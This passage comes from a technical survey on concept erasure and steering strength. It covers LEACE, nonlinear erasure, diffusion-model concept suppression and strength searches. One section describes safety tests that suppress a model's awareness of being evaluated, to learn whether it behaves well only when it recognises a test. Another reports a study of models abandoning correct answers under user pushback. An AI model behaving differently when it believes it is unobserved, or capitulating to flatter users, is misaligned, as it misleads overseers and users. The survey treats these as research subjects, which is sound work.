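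A linear classifier with more than two classes can also recover an erased concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) showed this in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, using an arrangement like the four points above. A four-way classifier can identify which quadrant an activation is in, which reveals the concept. They also proved that a two-class classifier can't leak the concept this way, under some assumptions about the form of its predictions.

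Something similar may have happened on Bias in Bios, a dataset of about 400,000 short online biographies labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. LEACE reduced a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions from BERT activations only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between how often the classifier correctly recognised women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose again to 0.158.

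The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe performing at chance on those data is no evidence, because LEACE produces that result by construction.

They also identify a conflict that no choice of strength resolves. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, with the proportions reversed for men. If gender is erased within each profession, nurses of both genders might average 10 along some direction and surgeons of both genders 0. Women then average 8 overall and men average 2, so a linear probe can still predict gender across the whole dataset. Equalising those overall averages requires giving nurses and surgeons the same mean, which prevents any linear probe from predicting profession. He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever a two-class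 task and a two-class concept are associated.

Their practical case was chest X-rays shared for diagnosing a collapsed lung, where the concept to hide was the presence of a chest tube. After LEACE, a probe tested on all patients together did worse at detecting chest tubes than a guess based on the diagnosis alone, but it could still detect them among patients with the same diagnosis. If the recipient is allowed to know the diagnosis, it makes sense to erase the concept within each diagnosis. He and colleagues' variant of LEACE does this, and it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE.

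### Keeping fewer dimensions

Erasing everything a nonlinear probe could use generally requires removing more than k − 1 dimensions. LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), learns a projection of a chosen rank that makes the class distributions as similar as possible. The rank, which is the number of dimensions kept, sets the strength, and a lower rank means stronger erasure. The results below are for BERT activations on Bias in Bios, with a linear erasure step first and nonlinear probes afterwards.

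| | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Reducing the rank from 150 to 50 made gender less than two points harder to predict but lowered profession accuracy by more than eleven points. Saillenfest and Lemberger say no rank is best for every purpose. They suggest either limiting how predictable the concept may be and keeping the largest rank that meets the limit, or plotting both measures and looking for a plateau like this one in the concept's predictability.

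If the goal is a fairer classifier, a much weaker erasure may be enough. Keeping 350 dimensions reduced the gap between women and men from 0.156 to 0.104 and left profession accuracy at 72.7%.

The method did less well on DIAL, a set of tweets where the task is to predict sentiment and the sensitive label is race, inferred from dialect. With 15 dimensions kept, accuracy was 57.2% for race and 70.2% for sentiment. Two older nonlinear methods reached 53.7% and 73.9%, which is better on both measures. A projection can only delete whole directions, so it is poorly suited to erasing a concept that is encoded nonlinearly.

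### Penalising dependence

Other methods train a network to transform the activations and penalise any remaining dependence on the concept. The usual penalty is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly smooth functions of the activation vary with smooth functions of the concept. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if the activation and the concept are fully independent.

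Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, apply this penalty in repeated rounds and measure both accuracies after each round. This gives a curve from no erasure to nearly complete erasure. On BERT, the best earlier methods left accuracy on the erased concept 8 to 14 points above chance, depending on the dataset and on whether the model had been fine-tuned. Obliviator brought it close to chance in every case.

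Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a single weight λ:

loss = reconstruction error + λ · HSIC

One network produces the erased representation, and a second reconstructs the original activation from it and the concept label. The second network receives the label separately, so the erased representation can drop the concept without making reconstruction harder. Raising λ puts more weight on erasure. Simai and colleagues trained a separate model for each value of λ and compared the resulting curve with Obliviator's at similar gender accuracy on Bias in Bios. Obliviator's range covers versions with and without access to the profession labels.

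| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, reconstruction method | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The advantage is large and appears in all four models, although the method never uses profession labels. The Llama result of 63% is still well above guessing, so erasure is incomplete. Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and exact independence would together keep as much information as possible, but training doesn't guarantee either.

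These methods suit someone who wants to pass the resulting representations to another classifier. Putting them back into a running language model is harder. Avitan and colleagues note that Obliviator's output may not even have the same number of dimensions as the original activation.

### When perfect erasure costs something else

Perfect erasure leaves no information about the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives an upper bound on how much other information can remain. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) assumes that each activation belongs to exactly one concept group, and the bound is then

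retained information ≤ H(X|A)

where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about the activation X that remains once someone knows the concept A. If female nurses, female surgeons, male nurses and male surgeons are equally common, an activation that encodes both facts holds 2 bits. Gender accounts for one of them. Keeping only the profession retains the other, so erasure costs nothing except gender.

The paper reaches the bound when the groups' distributions are the same up to relabelling, and states that unequal distributions put it out of reach. That is correct for an eraser that always turns the same activation into the same output. An eraser that uses chance can still reach the bound. Suppose women are nurses half the time and men nine times in ten. Use three outputs:

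- Female nurses always get A, and female surgeons get B or C in a ratio of 4 to 1.
- Male nurses get A or B in a ratio of 5 to 4, and male surgeons always get C.

The output is now A, B or C in 50%, 40% and 10% of cases for both genders, so it can't be used to infer gender. Someone who also knows the person's gender can still work out the profession from it.

An eraser can reach the bound and still lose the useful information. In the earlier dataset, where 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, an eraser could give one output for female nurses and male surgeons, and another for everyone else. This hides gender perfectly and retains the maximum of 0.72 bits. But the output only shows whether someone has the usual profession for their gender, and on its own it gives no information about the profession.

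With gender fully erased, no predictor can identify profession in that dataset with more than 70% accuracy. It must predict "nurse" equally often for women and men, although 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. Whatever rate it uses, its average error across the two groups is at least 30%. Perfect erasure must therefore harm any task whose answer is associated with the concept, but it can spare content independent of the concept.

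Simai and colleagues simulated this with activations built from three hidden numbers and a concept with four values. They made the concept depend more and more on the first number. A nonlinear probe stayed at chance throughout, and the other two numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. Only the first number became harder to recover, gradually at first and more severely as the dependence grew.

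Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender from DeepSeek's representations reduced profession accuracy only slightly when they used the profession labels. They conclude that the trade-off between erasure and accuracy reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a link in the real world. This probably explains the differences between models, since all of them were tested on the same data. But some loss is unavoidable when the task and the concept are associated. In another experiment, the trade-off got worse when 80% of the happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of the sad tweets were in the other. They attribute this to a biased estimate of the dependence, but if their test data had the same skew, the 70% ceiling would also apply.

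### Whether partial erasure has a clear meaning

Removing a share β of a component is a poor way to erase part of the information. In the example with means of 4 and 6, suppose each class is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold sorts 84% of cases correctly. Removing half of the component about the mean halves the gap between the classes but also halves the spread within them, so a new probe still reaches 84%. The same is true at β = 0.99, and in principle all the information remains until β is exactly 1.

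A partial β still weakens the signal to the model's later layers, because their weights are fixed and can't adapt to the smaller gap. A partial β is also easy to interpret when the goal is to change a graded value. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, fitted a regression to predict how strongly a verb prefers "gave her a book" to "gave a book to her". Their full-strength edit moves the predicted value to a chosen target, and smaller fractions move it part of the way.

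Lowering the rank or raising λ can remove information gradually. Ravfogel and colleagues precisely define how much remains. Representations ε-guard a concept if the best probe from a chosen family improves on guessing by less than ε. With two equally common classes, guessing has a loss of 1 bit per example. If the best linear probe reduces the loss to 0.9 bits, linear probes can still recover 0.1 bits. Stronger probes may recover more, as in the example with four points, where a linear probe recovers 0 bits and a nonlinear one recovers the full 1 bit.

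*Fundamental Limits* avoids having to choose a probe by measuring the true information that remains about the concept. Its bound implies that an eraser that keeps 1.5 of the 2 bits in the first example, with nurses and surgeons, must leak at least half a bit about gender. But the true information is very hard to estimate for activations with thousands of dimensions, so in practice people use probes.

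Avitan and colleagues make measurements of erasure comparable by limiting how far an eraser may reduce accuracy on a control task. Their own method moves each activation in small steps, each limited to a set share of the activation's average distance to its nearest neighbours among unedited activations. With a one-point limit on the accuracy loss, their best version left the concept readable at 1.6 points above chance on average, across the 33 of 39 language-model settings where it met the limit. With a three-point limit, the average was 0.0 points above chance over 37 settings. They chose the stopping point using the same test data on which they report results, which biases the results in favour of any method that works in steps.

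A result of 0.0 also applies only to the small two-layer network used as the probe. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe without ruining the representation is intractable unless someone knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form, and no practical probe would beat chance even though all the information was still there.

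## How strongly to suppress a concept in what a model produces

Setting β = 2 is a common default for keeping a concept out of a model's output, although it undoes an erasure. It reverses the concept's component, and the later layers respond roughly as they would to the opposite of the concept. A new probe could still read the concept, even if the model no longer expresses it. A probe can also read a concept along a direction whose removal has no detectable effect on the output.

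The right strength for suppression depends on how often the concept still appears in the output and on what else changes. Image generators provide the clearest evidence, because researchers can use detectors to count how often a concept appears across thousands of pictures. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each of several steps, guided by a text prompt. At every step, researchers can edit the model's activations for the prompt's tokens and for patches of the picture.

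### What β = 1 and β = 2 mean

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) puts weakening, removing and switching a concept on one scale. The usual edit subtracts β times the activation's component along the concept direction s. A β below 1 weakens the concept, 1 removes it, and 2 switches it for its opposite. Above 2, the opposite becomes stronger than the original concept was. If s points along the difference between the class means, the edit multiplies the covariance between the activations and the concept label by 1 − β, so β = 2 reverses its sign.

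Gaintseva and colleagues prove that these are the smallest edits with those effects if the activations have a mean of zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so the smallest edit has to correct for their mean and covariance, as LEACE does.

Switching also requires that every example show either the concept or its opposite, and that the two be about equally common. Suppose the class means are 10 apart and the overall mean is zero. If the concept appears in half the examples, the class means are 5 and −5, and β = 2 exchanges them. If it appears in one example in ten, the means are 9 and −1, and β = 2 turns them into −9 and 1. The concept's mean is then far below −1, the original mean of the other examples, which a β of about 1.11 would have matched.

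A picture can show neither a horse nor a motorcycle, so the two concepts aren't opposites. For such pairs, MidSteer gives activations for the first concept the covariance of the second. In this version, β = 1 already makes the full switch. The table shows the results when Gaintseva and colleagues tried to turn horses into motorcycles in SDXL, an image generator. The scores measure how well the pictures match each word.

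| | Horse prompts: horse / motorcycle | Motorcycle prompts: horse / motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 71.0 / 49.1 | 51.8 / 70.7 |
| Plain steering, β = 2 | 52.1 / 69.5 | 68.3 / 52.9 |
| LEACE version, β = 2 | 51.2 / 68.8 | 67.6 / 53.3 |
| MidSteer, β = 1 | 51.2 / 68.7 | 51.9 / 70.7 |

All three methods turned horses into motorcycles, but the two at β = 2 also turned motorcycles into horses.

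The scale describes average activations, and the output may not change to the same degree. Gaintseva and colleagues also tried to switch toxicity for helpfulness in Llama 2 7B Chat. At β = 5, five times the nominal full switch, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score only from 0.371 to 0.281. Plain steering at β = 5 left toxicity at 0.380 and lowered the score for unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10. β = 1 is therefore a sensible place to start a search, but it may not remove the concept.

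### Scaling the push with the prompt

Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, adapt the strength to each prompt. They subtract a steering vector from the prompt's activations in the image generator Flux.1 and then restore each activation's length. The strength is

α = γ · c · p / (1 − p)

where γ is a base strength. The gate c is the cosine between an embedding of the prompt and an embedding of the concept's name, with a lower limit of 0 and a cap of 0.15. A classifier estimates p, the probability that the concept is present in the current activations, and the factor p/(1 − p) has its own cap of 20. With γ = 250 and p = 0.5, a prompt with a cosine of 0.04 gets a strength of 10, and one at the cap gets 37.5. A prompt with a cosine of zero or below gets no push.

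They tested nudity suppression on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A detector found 612 exposed body parts in the unsteered pictures, 342 with the best of five other methods, and 105 with γ = 250. The next table compares versions with and without the cosine gate. Its last two columns show FID and caption match for 5,000 ordinary captions. FID measures how far the pictures as a group differ from a reference set, so lower is better, while caption match should be high.

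| | Detections | FID | Caption match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 612 | 31.63 | 31.59 |
| Cosine gate, γ = 250 | 105 | 31.91 | 31.50 |
| No cosine gate, γ = 25 | 112 | 32.16 | 31.42 |
| No cosine gate, γ = 30 | 85 | 32.3 | 31.18 |
| No cosine gate, γ = 35 | 52 | 32.5 | 30.84 |

At about the same level of suppression (105 and 112 detections), the gate roughly halved the damage to ordinary pictures. The damage was small with or without the gate, and the ungated version could suppress the concept further. The gate has the advantage of leaving unrelated prompts unchanged. At γ = 225, it was fully closed for 44% to 77% of the ordinary captions, depending on the concept.

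Because the gate compares the prompt with the concept's name, it responds less to indirect descriptions. Only 4.2% of the benchmark's nudity prompts reached the cap. In a slower version of Flux.1, detections fell by 90% on prompts that explicitly referred to nudity but by 73% on the other prompts, which accounted for most of the detections.

The cap prevents a different failure. Without it, a prompt that closely matches the concept triggers very strong suppression, which can remove the whole person from the picture along with the nudity. Konovalova and colleagues show example images of this, but the examples don't show how often it happens.

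A prompt-level gate also can't confine the change to one part of the picture. In tests of removing glasses, hats and smiles, raising γ from 10 to 30 reduced the share of pictures that still showed the unwanted feature from 79.5% to 49.1%, but it also raised a measure of visual change in the rest of the picture from 0.27 to 0.54.

### Protecting concepts that share the direction

CASteer, an earlier method, sets the size of the push separately for each patch of the picture:

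h ← h − β · max(h·s, 0) · s

The edit leaves patches with a negative component along s unchanged, but other concepts can also have positive components along s. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example in *RASteer* of removing the cartoon character Sonic while keeping Snoopy. At the default threshold, Sonic's direction triggered the edit on 65% of Snoopy's activations and missed 21% of Sonic's.

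RASteer keeps β fixed, at 2 by default, and changes the steering direction. It builds steering vectors for the concepts to keep and measures the overlap o, the share of the target direction's squared length that lies in the space they span. It then removes a fraction 1 − o of the part in that space and rescales the result to length one, so it protects the kept concepts less when the overlap is larger. For example, if the target direction has a shared part of length 0.8 and a specific part of length 0.6, o is 0.64 and the method removes 36% of the shared part. The new direction has a cosine of 0.98 with the original. Removing the whole shared part would lower the cosine to 0.60, and the edit might then fail to suppress the target concept.

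On the same nudity benchmark, Stable Diffusion 1.4 started with 612 detections, as Flux.1 did. CASteer reduced them to 24 and RASteer to 13. The next table shows how often a classifier still recognised the target after Wu and colleagues tried to remove it.

| | Snoopy | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|
| Original direction | 25.4% | 51.7% |
| Adaptive removal of the shared part | 10.8% | 32.9% |
| Full removal of the shared part | 12.1% | 11.2% |

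Taking the retained concepts into account clearly helps, and it also kept those concepts closer to their original appearance. The evidence for adapting the amount removed to the overlap is weaker, because full removal suppressed Van Gogh's style much better by this measure and disturbed the retained concepts less. Adaptive removal did better for both targets on a second measure, which was how well the pictures matched the target's name.

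Adapting the direction didn't remove the need to choose the strength β. As Wu and colleagues raised β from 1.5 to 4, the share of pictures in which the classifier recognised an erased style fell from 38.2% to 1.7%, but its accuracy on retained styles also fell, from 99.0% to 93.3%. A higher β does not always suppress more, since nudity detections reached a minimum of 4 at β = 3 and rose to 16 at β = 4.

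*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) instead caps the average relative change it makes at each denoising step at 0.2. It uses a single sparse autoencoder for four parts of SDXL and all 50 steps, and selects ten features per concept in each part. It subtracts the top-ranked feature multiplied by five for nudity and by ten for other concepts, with smaller multiples for lower-ranked features.

On 142 prompts, the number of pictures with detected nudity fell from 59 to 1, while the best earlier method left 16. This comparison counts only detections, so it doesn't show how much suppression changes unrelated pictures. With multipliers of 5 and 10, the cap may determine much of the actual strength, but the main experiments don't isolate its effect.

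The examples do show side effects. Suppressing a horse sometimes put a person in its place, and suppressing a green truck left green in the background. One of the features that Lei and Yao selected for horses was also among the top ten for cats and dogs.

### Does overlap force a trade-off?

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that no method can fully remove a concept without damaging others that overlap with it. They define the overlap κ as the share of the target's region of activation space that other concepts also occupy. Their bound is

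average shift in other concepts' activations ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

where ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still produces the target. L is the largest change in the probability of a concept per unit of distance between activations.

Suppose some prompts always produced a horse before the edit and do so with probability at most ε afterwards. Their activations must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. Other concepts share a fraction κ of the same activation region, so their activations must move too. For horses, the measured values are κ = 0.81 and L = 0.174, so an ε of 0.05 gives a minimum average shift of about 4.4.

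Wang and colleagues checked some of the premises. Six methods that removed the concept of horses shifted the activations for horse prompts by about 6 to 16 units. TRUST, one of the six, shifted activations by 15.8 for horses, 8.8 for related animals and 3.1 for unrelated concepts. They estimated L by rewording prompts in the unedited model, and no pair of prompts gave a value above 0.174.

These checks leave gaps in the proof:

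- The proof compares the original model with the edited one, while the estimate of L comes from the original alone. An edit to layers after the measured one could remove horses without moving the measured activations at all, and then no finite L would work.
- Two activations count as overlapping if they are close together, but they need not be identical. A sufficiently precise gate could move a horse's activation and leave a nearby donkey's alone.
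- κ is a share of the target's region, whereas the bound concerns an average over prompts for all other concepts. A large overlap between horses and donkeys implies nothing about castles, so linking the two quantities takes an extra assumption.

The theorem therefore makes a trade-off plausible for edits that shift whole regions of activations, but doesn't establish it for every possible method.

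The experiments compared thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Results are averaged over dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, except for one method that covered only the four animals. Indirect prompts describe a setting typical of the target, such as a jockey at a racetrack, without naming the target. The unedited model produced the target from these prompts 58.7% of the time. The last column shows how often related concepts remained recognisable, relative to the unedited model.

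| | Target removed, direct prompts | Target returns, indirect prompts | Related concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

No method removed the target on more than 90% of direct prompts while keeping more than 80% of related concepts. TRUST came closest, removing the target on 94.2% of direct prompts and keeping 76.4% of related concepts. Current methods therefore face a trade-off, but how many related concepts they keep also depends heavily on the method. SLD and STEREO removed the target about equally often, yet SLD kept over three times as many related concepts.

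The damage also rose with overlap, at least for STEREO, which kept 32.0% of related concepts for castles (κ = 0.27) but only 1.8% for dogs (κ = 0.89). Part of this is because the related concepts for dogs were puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers. These are all dogs, so a method that removes dogs completely has to remove them. Similarly, mares alone accounted for 0.78 of the 0.81 overlap for horses. Donkeys, which someone might reasonably want to keep, overlapped by 0.41. In a further test with five other targets and four methods, the average share of related concepts kept fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

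Anyone choosing a suppression strength therefore has to decide first which related concepts are part of the target. For example, worse images of labradors count as damage only if the model is still supposed to draw labradors.

### Suppressing a behaviour in a language model

Language models often abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction behind this behaviour in eight models. They asked factual questions, objected to the answers and recorded whether the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The direction is the average difference, within the same question, between activations before the model switched and activations before it kept its answer.

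They used AUROC to measure how well each direction separated switches from holds. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen switch scores higher than a randomly chosen hold. Guessing gives 0.5, and they set 0.70 as the minimum for a usable direction. They then removed the direction completely (β = 1) at every layer in three models and tested the models on new questions.

| | AUROC | Change in switching rate, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
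|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

In Qwen2.5 7B, the switching rate fell by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0%. The share of cases where the model withdrew its answer without giving another barely changed, so it hadn't simply become evasive. In Llama, removing a direction that had passed the minimum made no measurable difference, so a direction can be readable without the model using it.

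Aamir and Bin Adil treat the 1.5B model as a negative control. Its direction had failed the test, so a clear effect from ablating it would have suggested that ablation disturbs models in some general way. This is a weak control for the 7B result, because a smaller model may react differently to the same disturbance. The confidence intervals for the two Qwen models also overlap so much that the data don't show a larger effect in the 7B model.

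### Why the control must have equal size

Ablation could make Qwen2.5 7B keep its first answer by removing its tendency to give in, or by damaging its processing of the user's objection. Removing an unrelated direction from the same model would help distinguish these explanations, provided both interventions change the activations by the same amount.

A random direction at β = 1 doesn't meet this condition. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length, so removing it gives a relative size ρ of about 0.016. Removing a concept with a score of 0.1 gives a ρ of 0.1, more than six times as much. If the random ablation has no effect, it may only be because the change was so small. A fair control would subtract, at each token, a vector along the random direction with the same length as the change from the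 real ablation.

Random directions can be too easy a comparison, even when the interventions are the same size. Aparin and Gaintseva found that rotations did more damage along directions in which activations naturally vary a lot, and activations don't vary that much along most random directions. Directions for unrelated concepts, built from contrasting texts in the same way as the target direction, are a more demanding control.

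The choice of control matters especially when suppression is part of a safety test. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) have described experiments that suppress representations of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, to find out whether the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. The experiments compare the results with the effects of intervening on control directions.

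Suppose suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested raises its rate of misbehaviour from 2% to 8%. If a control intervention of equal size raises the rate to 7%, most of the increase probably comes from general damage to the model. If the control leaves the rate at 2%, the model's good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test.

If the inhibition is too weak, the model would still recognise the test and behave the same, which could look like evidence that it behaves well even when it doesn't recognise a test. An unchanged result is reassuring only if the inhibition measurably reduced the model's awareness of being tested. If the model mentions being tested less often, that alone doesn't establish this, since it may still recognise the test without saying so.

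## Choosing one fixed strength by search

Searching for one strength to use on every input is easy, but it is harder to decide what makes a strength the best and to measure that on text that may be incoherent.

### The steps of a search

1. Choose the layer and the token positions.
2. List the strengths to try, from zero up to a value where the text clearly breaks down.
3. Generate text at every strength for a set of tuning prompts that played no part in building the vector.
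4. Score each output for the concept and for quality.
5. Apply a rule that turns the scores into one strength.
6. Fix that strength and measure its effects on new prompts.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran this search separately for each of 500 concepts, taken from a published list of sparse autoencoder features. They steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each. For every concept, they drew ten general instructions of the kind people give a chatbot and generated up to 128 tokens for each instruction at each of 14 strengths. They expressed each strength as a multiple of the largest activation the concept reached in their data, so they could use the same 14 multiples for concepts with very different activation scales. They used five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to test it. This required 70,000 texts for one method at one layer, so a thorough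 search takes a lot of computation.

Choosing the layer before the strength is risky, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged. In *AxBench*, as strength rose, the concept became more prominent and then faded in the earlier layers, but mostly kept growing in the later ones. The layer that looks best at a low strength could therefore differ from the one that looks best at a high strength. Sweeping strengths at each candidate layer and comparing the layers at their best strengths is safer but requires more runs.

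### Four rules, four answers

Suppose a sweep over five strengths gives the scores below for concept presence c and quality q. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the unsteered model has a quality of 1. Their harmonic mean, 2cq/(c + q), is low whenever either score is low.

| Strength | Concept presence | Quality | Harmonic mean | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.70 | Smallest strength with presence of at least 0.5 |
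| 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.79 | Most presence with quality of at least 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 | Largest harmonic mean |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 | Most presence |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | None of these |

The same data support four different "best" strengths, depending on the selection rule, so a reported optimum is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used. The smallest sufficient strength makes sense when the concept only has to appear and any further change is unwanted. Choosing the strength at which the concept is most present ignores damage. Luo and colleagues set their strengths this way in the attention experiments.

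Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a version of the second rule, based on their theorems about how outputs respond to strength. They suggest capping the search at the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, for instance because a few tokens get all the probability or because the text no longer depends on the prompt, and then choosing the strength below the cap that makes the concept most present while keeping quality loss within a limit, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy. They don't test this method.

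A quality budget is useful because it requires someone to state how much damage is acceptable. In the table, allowing a loss of 0.10 gives a strength of 2, and allowing 0.25 gives 3. The drawback is that the rule tends to pick the largest strength the budget allows, because concept presence usually rises with strength up to that point. A strength that barely meets the budget on the tuning prompts can easily exceed it on new ones. Raj used a rule of this kind, which is probably one reason so many of the chosen strengths failed on new questions.

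Some researchers have looked for a safe range instead of a single value. In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic turned 29 features related to social bias up and down in Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a "sweet spot" between strengths of −5 and 5, where steering changed the model's answers with little loss of ability, but beyond that range its abilities deteriorated. A range like this narrows the search, but researchers still need a rule for choosing a value within it. The range also depends on how they measure ability. Wu and colleagues rated how well the model's responses followed the instruction, and found that this rating fell steadily as strength increased, for every method they tested.

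### Scoring with the harmonic mean

The third rule in the table is close to the one in *AxBench*. An AI judge rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it relates to the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, so a fluent essay about the Golden Gate Bridge scores zero if it ignores the user's request for a recipe.

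The lowest possible score above zero is 1, from three ratings of 1. Difference-of-means vectors averaged 0.239 at their chosen strengths, so at least 76% of their responses must have received a zero on at least one of the three ratings, even after a separate search for every concept.

Five tuning instructions are too few to find the best strength reliably at that success rate. If the best strength gives a passable response a quarter of the time, there is a 24% chance that all five responses will fail, in which case the search will probably settle on a worse strength. Because Wu and colleagues tested on separate instructions, this doesn't inflate the scores for steering and probably lowers them a little.

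In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) searched more carefully, clamping sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B to 20 different values from 100 to 575 and generating responses to 20 instructions at each. They chose each feature's value by cross-validation, selecting it on part of the responses, scoring it on the rest, and repeating with different splits. With features and labels from several Stack Exchange forums, steering scored about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. In *AxBench*, sparse autoencoder features had scored far below LoRA.

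Most of the gain Jørgensen and Hansen report seems to have come from better features and labels rather than from a better search. They write that the earlier benchmark used one strength for all features, whereas Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered different features and labelled them with the tags people had put on their forum posts. When they used 100 random features with the older, automatically generated labels, the results were much like those in the original benchmark. Attributing the gain to features and labels assumes that they tuned these 100 features in the same way as the others.

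### Aiming for a target

Sometimes there is a right amount of a concept to aim for, whereas all the rules so far treat more as better, at least until quality suffers. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) wanted models to match the average values of people in Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. They used the World Values Survey, which places countries on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression.

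They turned the survey's topics into 600 dilemmas with two options each, such as whether to support replacing religious holidays at work with elective ones. The probabilities a model gave to the two options determined its position on the map. The search then went as follows:

1. Steer each layer at a strength of 0.2, and keep the four layers where this changed the answers most consistently.
2. Build a steering vector from 180 of the 300 training dilemmas.
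3. Combine it with a prompt describing a typical person from the country, and try strengths from 0 to 0.6 on the other 120.
4. Choose the strength that puts the model closest to the country's position on the map.
5. Rebuild the vector from all 300 training dilemmas, keep the strength fixed, and test on 300 new ones.

The chosen strengths varied ninefold. For Denmark, they were 0.06 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.15 in both Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B. For India, they were 0.35 in Gemma and Qwen and 0.54 in Llama. The models started further from India than from Denmark, so it makes sense that India needed higher strengths. The distance to India fell from 3.59 to 0.63 in Qwen, but only from 2.45 to 1.86 in Llama, even though Llama's strength was close to the upper limit.

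Changing a single strength can only move a model along one path across the map. The search finds the point on that path closest to the target, but that point may still be far away. When the vector was used without a prompt, steering along one axis also moved the models along the other, by 72% to 81% as much on average.

A target rule can also choose badly if it ignores quality. In the table of five strengths, a rule with a target presence of 0.60 would pick strength 5, where the text has collapsed, because strength 1 misses the target by 0.05. Dang and colleagues reduced this risk with their limit of 0.6, above which perplexity got worse and the models hardly moved any further on the map. But they did not consider damage when choosing a strength within that limit. Adding the vector to the prompt lowered scores on a multilingual version of MMLU by a further 1.9 to 2.6 percentage points, depending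 on the model.

The case of Gemma and Denmark shows that a strength chosen by search can fail on new data. On the test dilemmas, the prompt alone brought the model to within 1.19 of the target. Adding the vector at the chosen strength of 0.06 left it 1.63 away. The search could have chosen zero, which would have done better. With a vector built while the country prompt was in place, the search chose 0.54 and the model ended up 2.09 away, hardly closer than the 2.14 it started from. These distances are uncertain enough that the gap between 1.19 and 1.63 may be noise, but 120 dilemmas were evidently not enough to rule out a poor choice.

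### How much the best value varies between models

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* lists the strengths it tried for several existing methods on four models of similar size:

- 3 to 4 for Mistral 7B
- 4 to 6 for Llama 3.1 8B
- 13 to 16 for Qwen2.5 7B
- 20 to 23 for Falcon 7B

The ranges come from an earlier paper on the ODESteer method. They are the strengths researchers searched, not the ones they found to be best, but a strength from the middle of Falcon's range would be about six times too large for Mistral's.

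Much of this spread probably comes from differences in units. The paper's method rotates activations and scales each rotation by the angle between the activation and the concept direction. On TruthfulQA, its best settings were about 0.4 for Qwen, 0.6 for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral. Across these three models, the older ranges differ about fourfold, while the new settings differ less than twofold. The methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of units, but it fits the earlier evidence that relative measures carry over between models better than raw ones.

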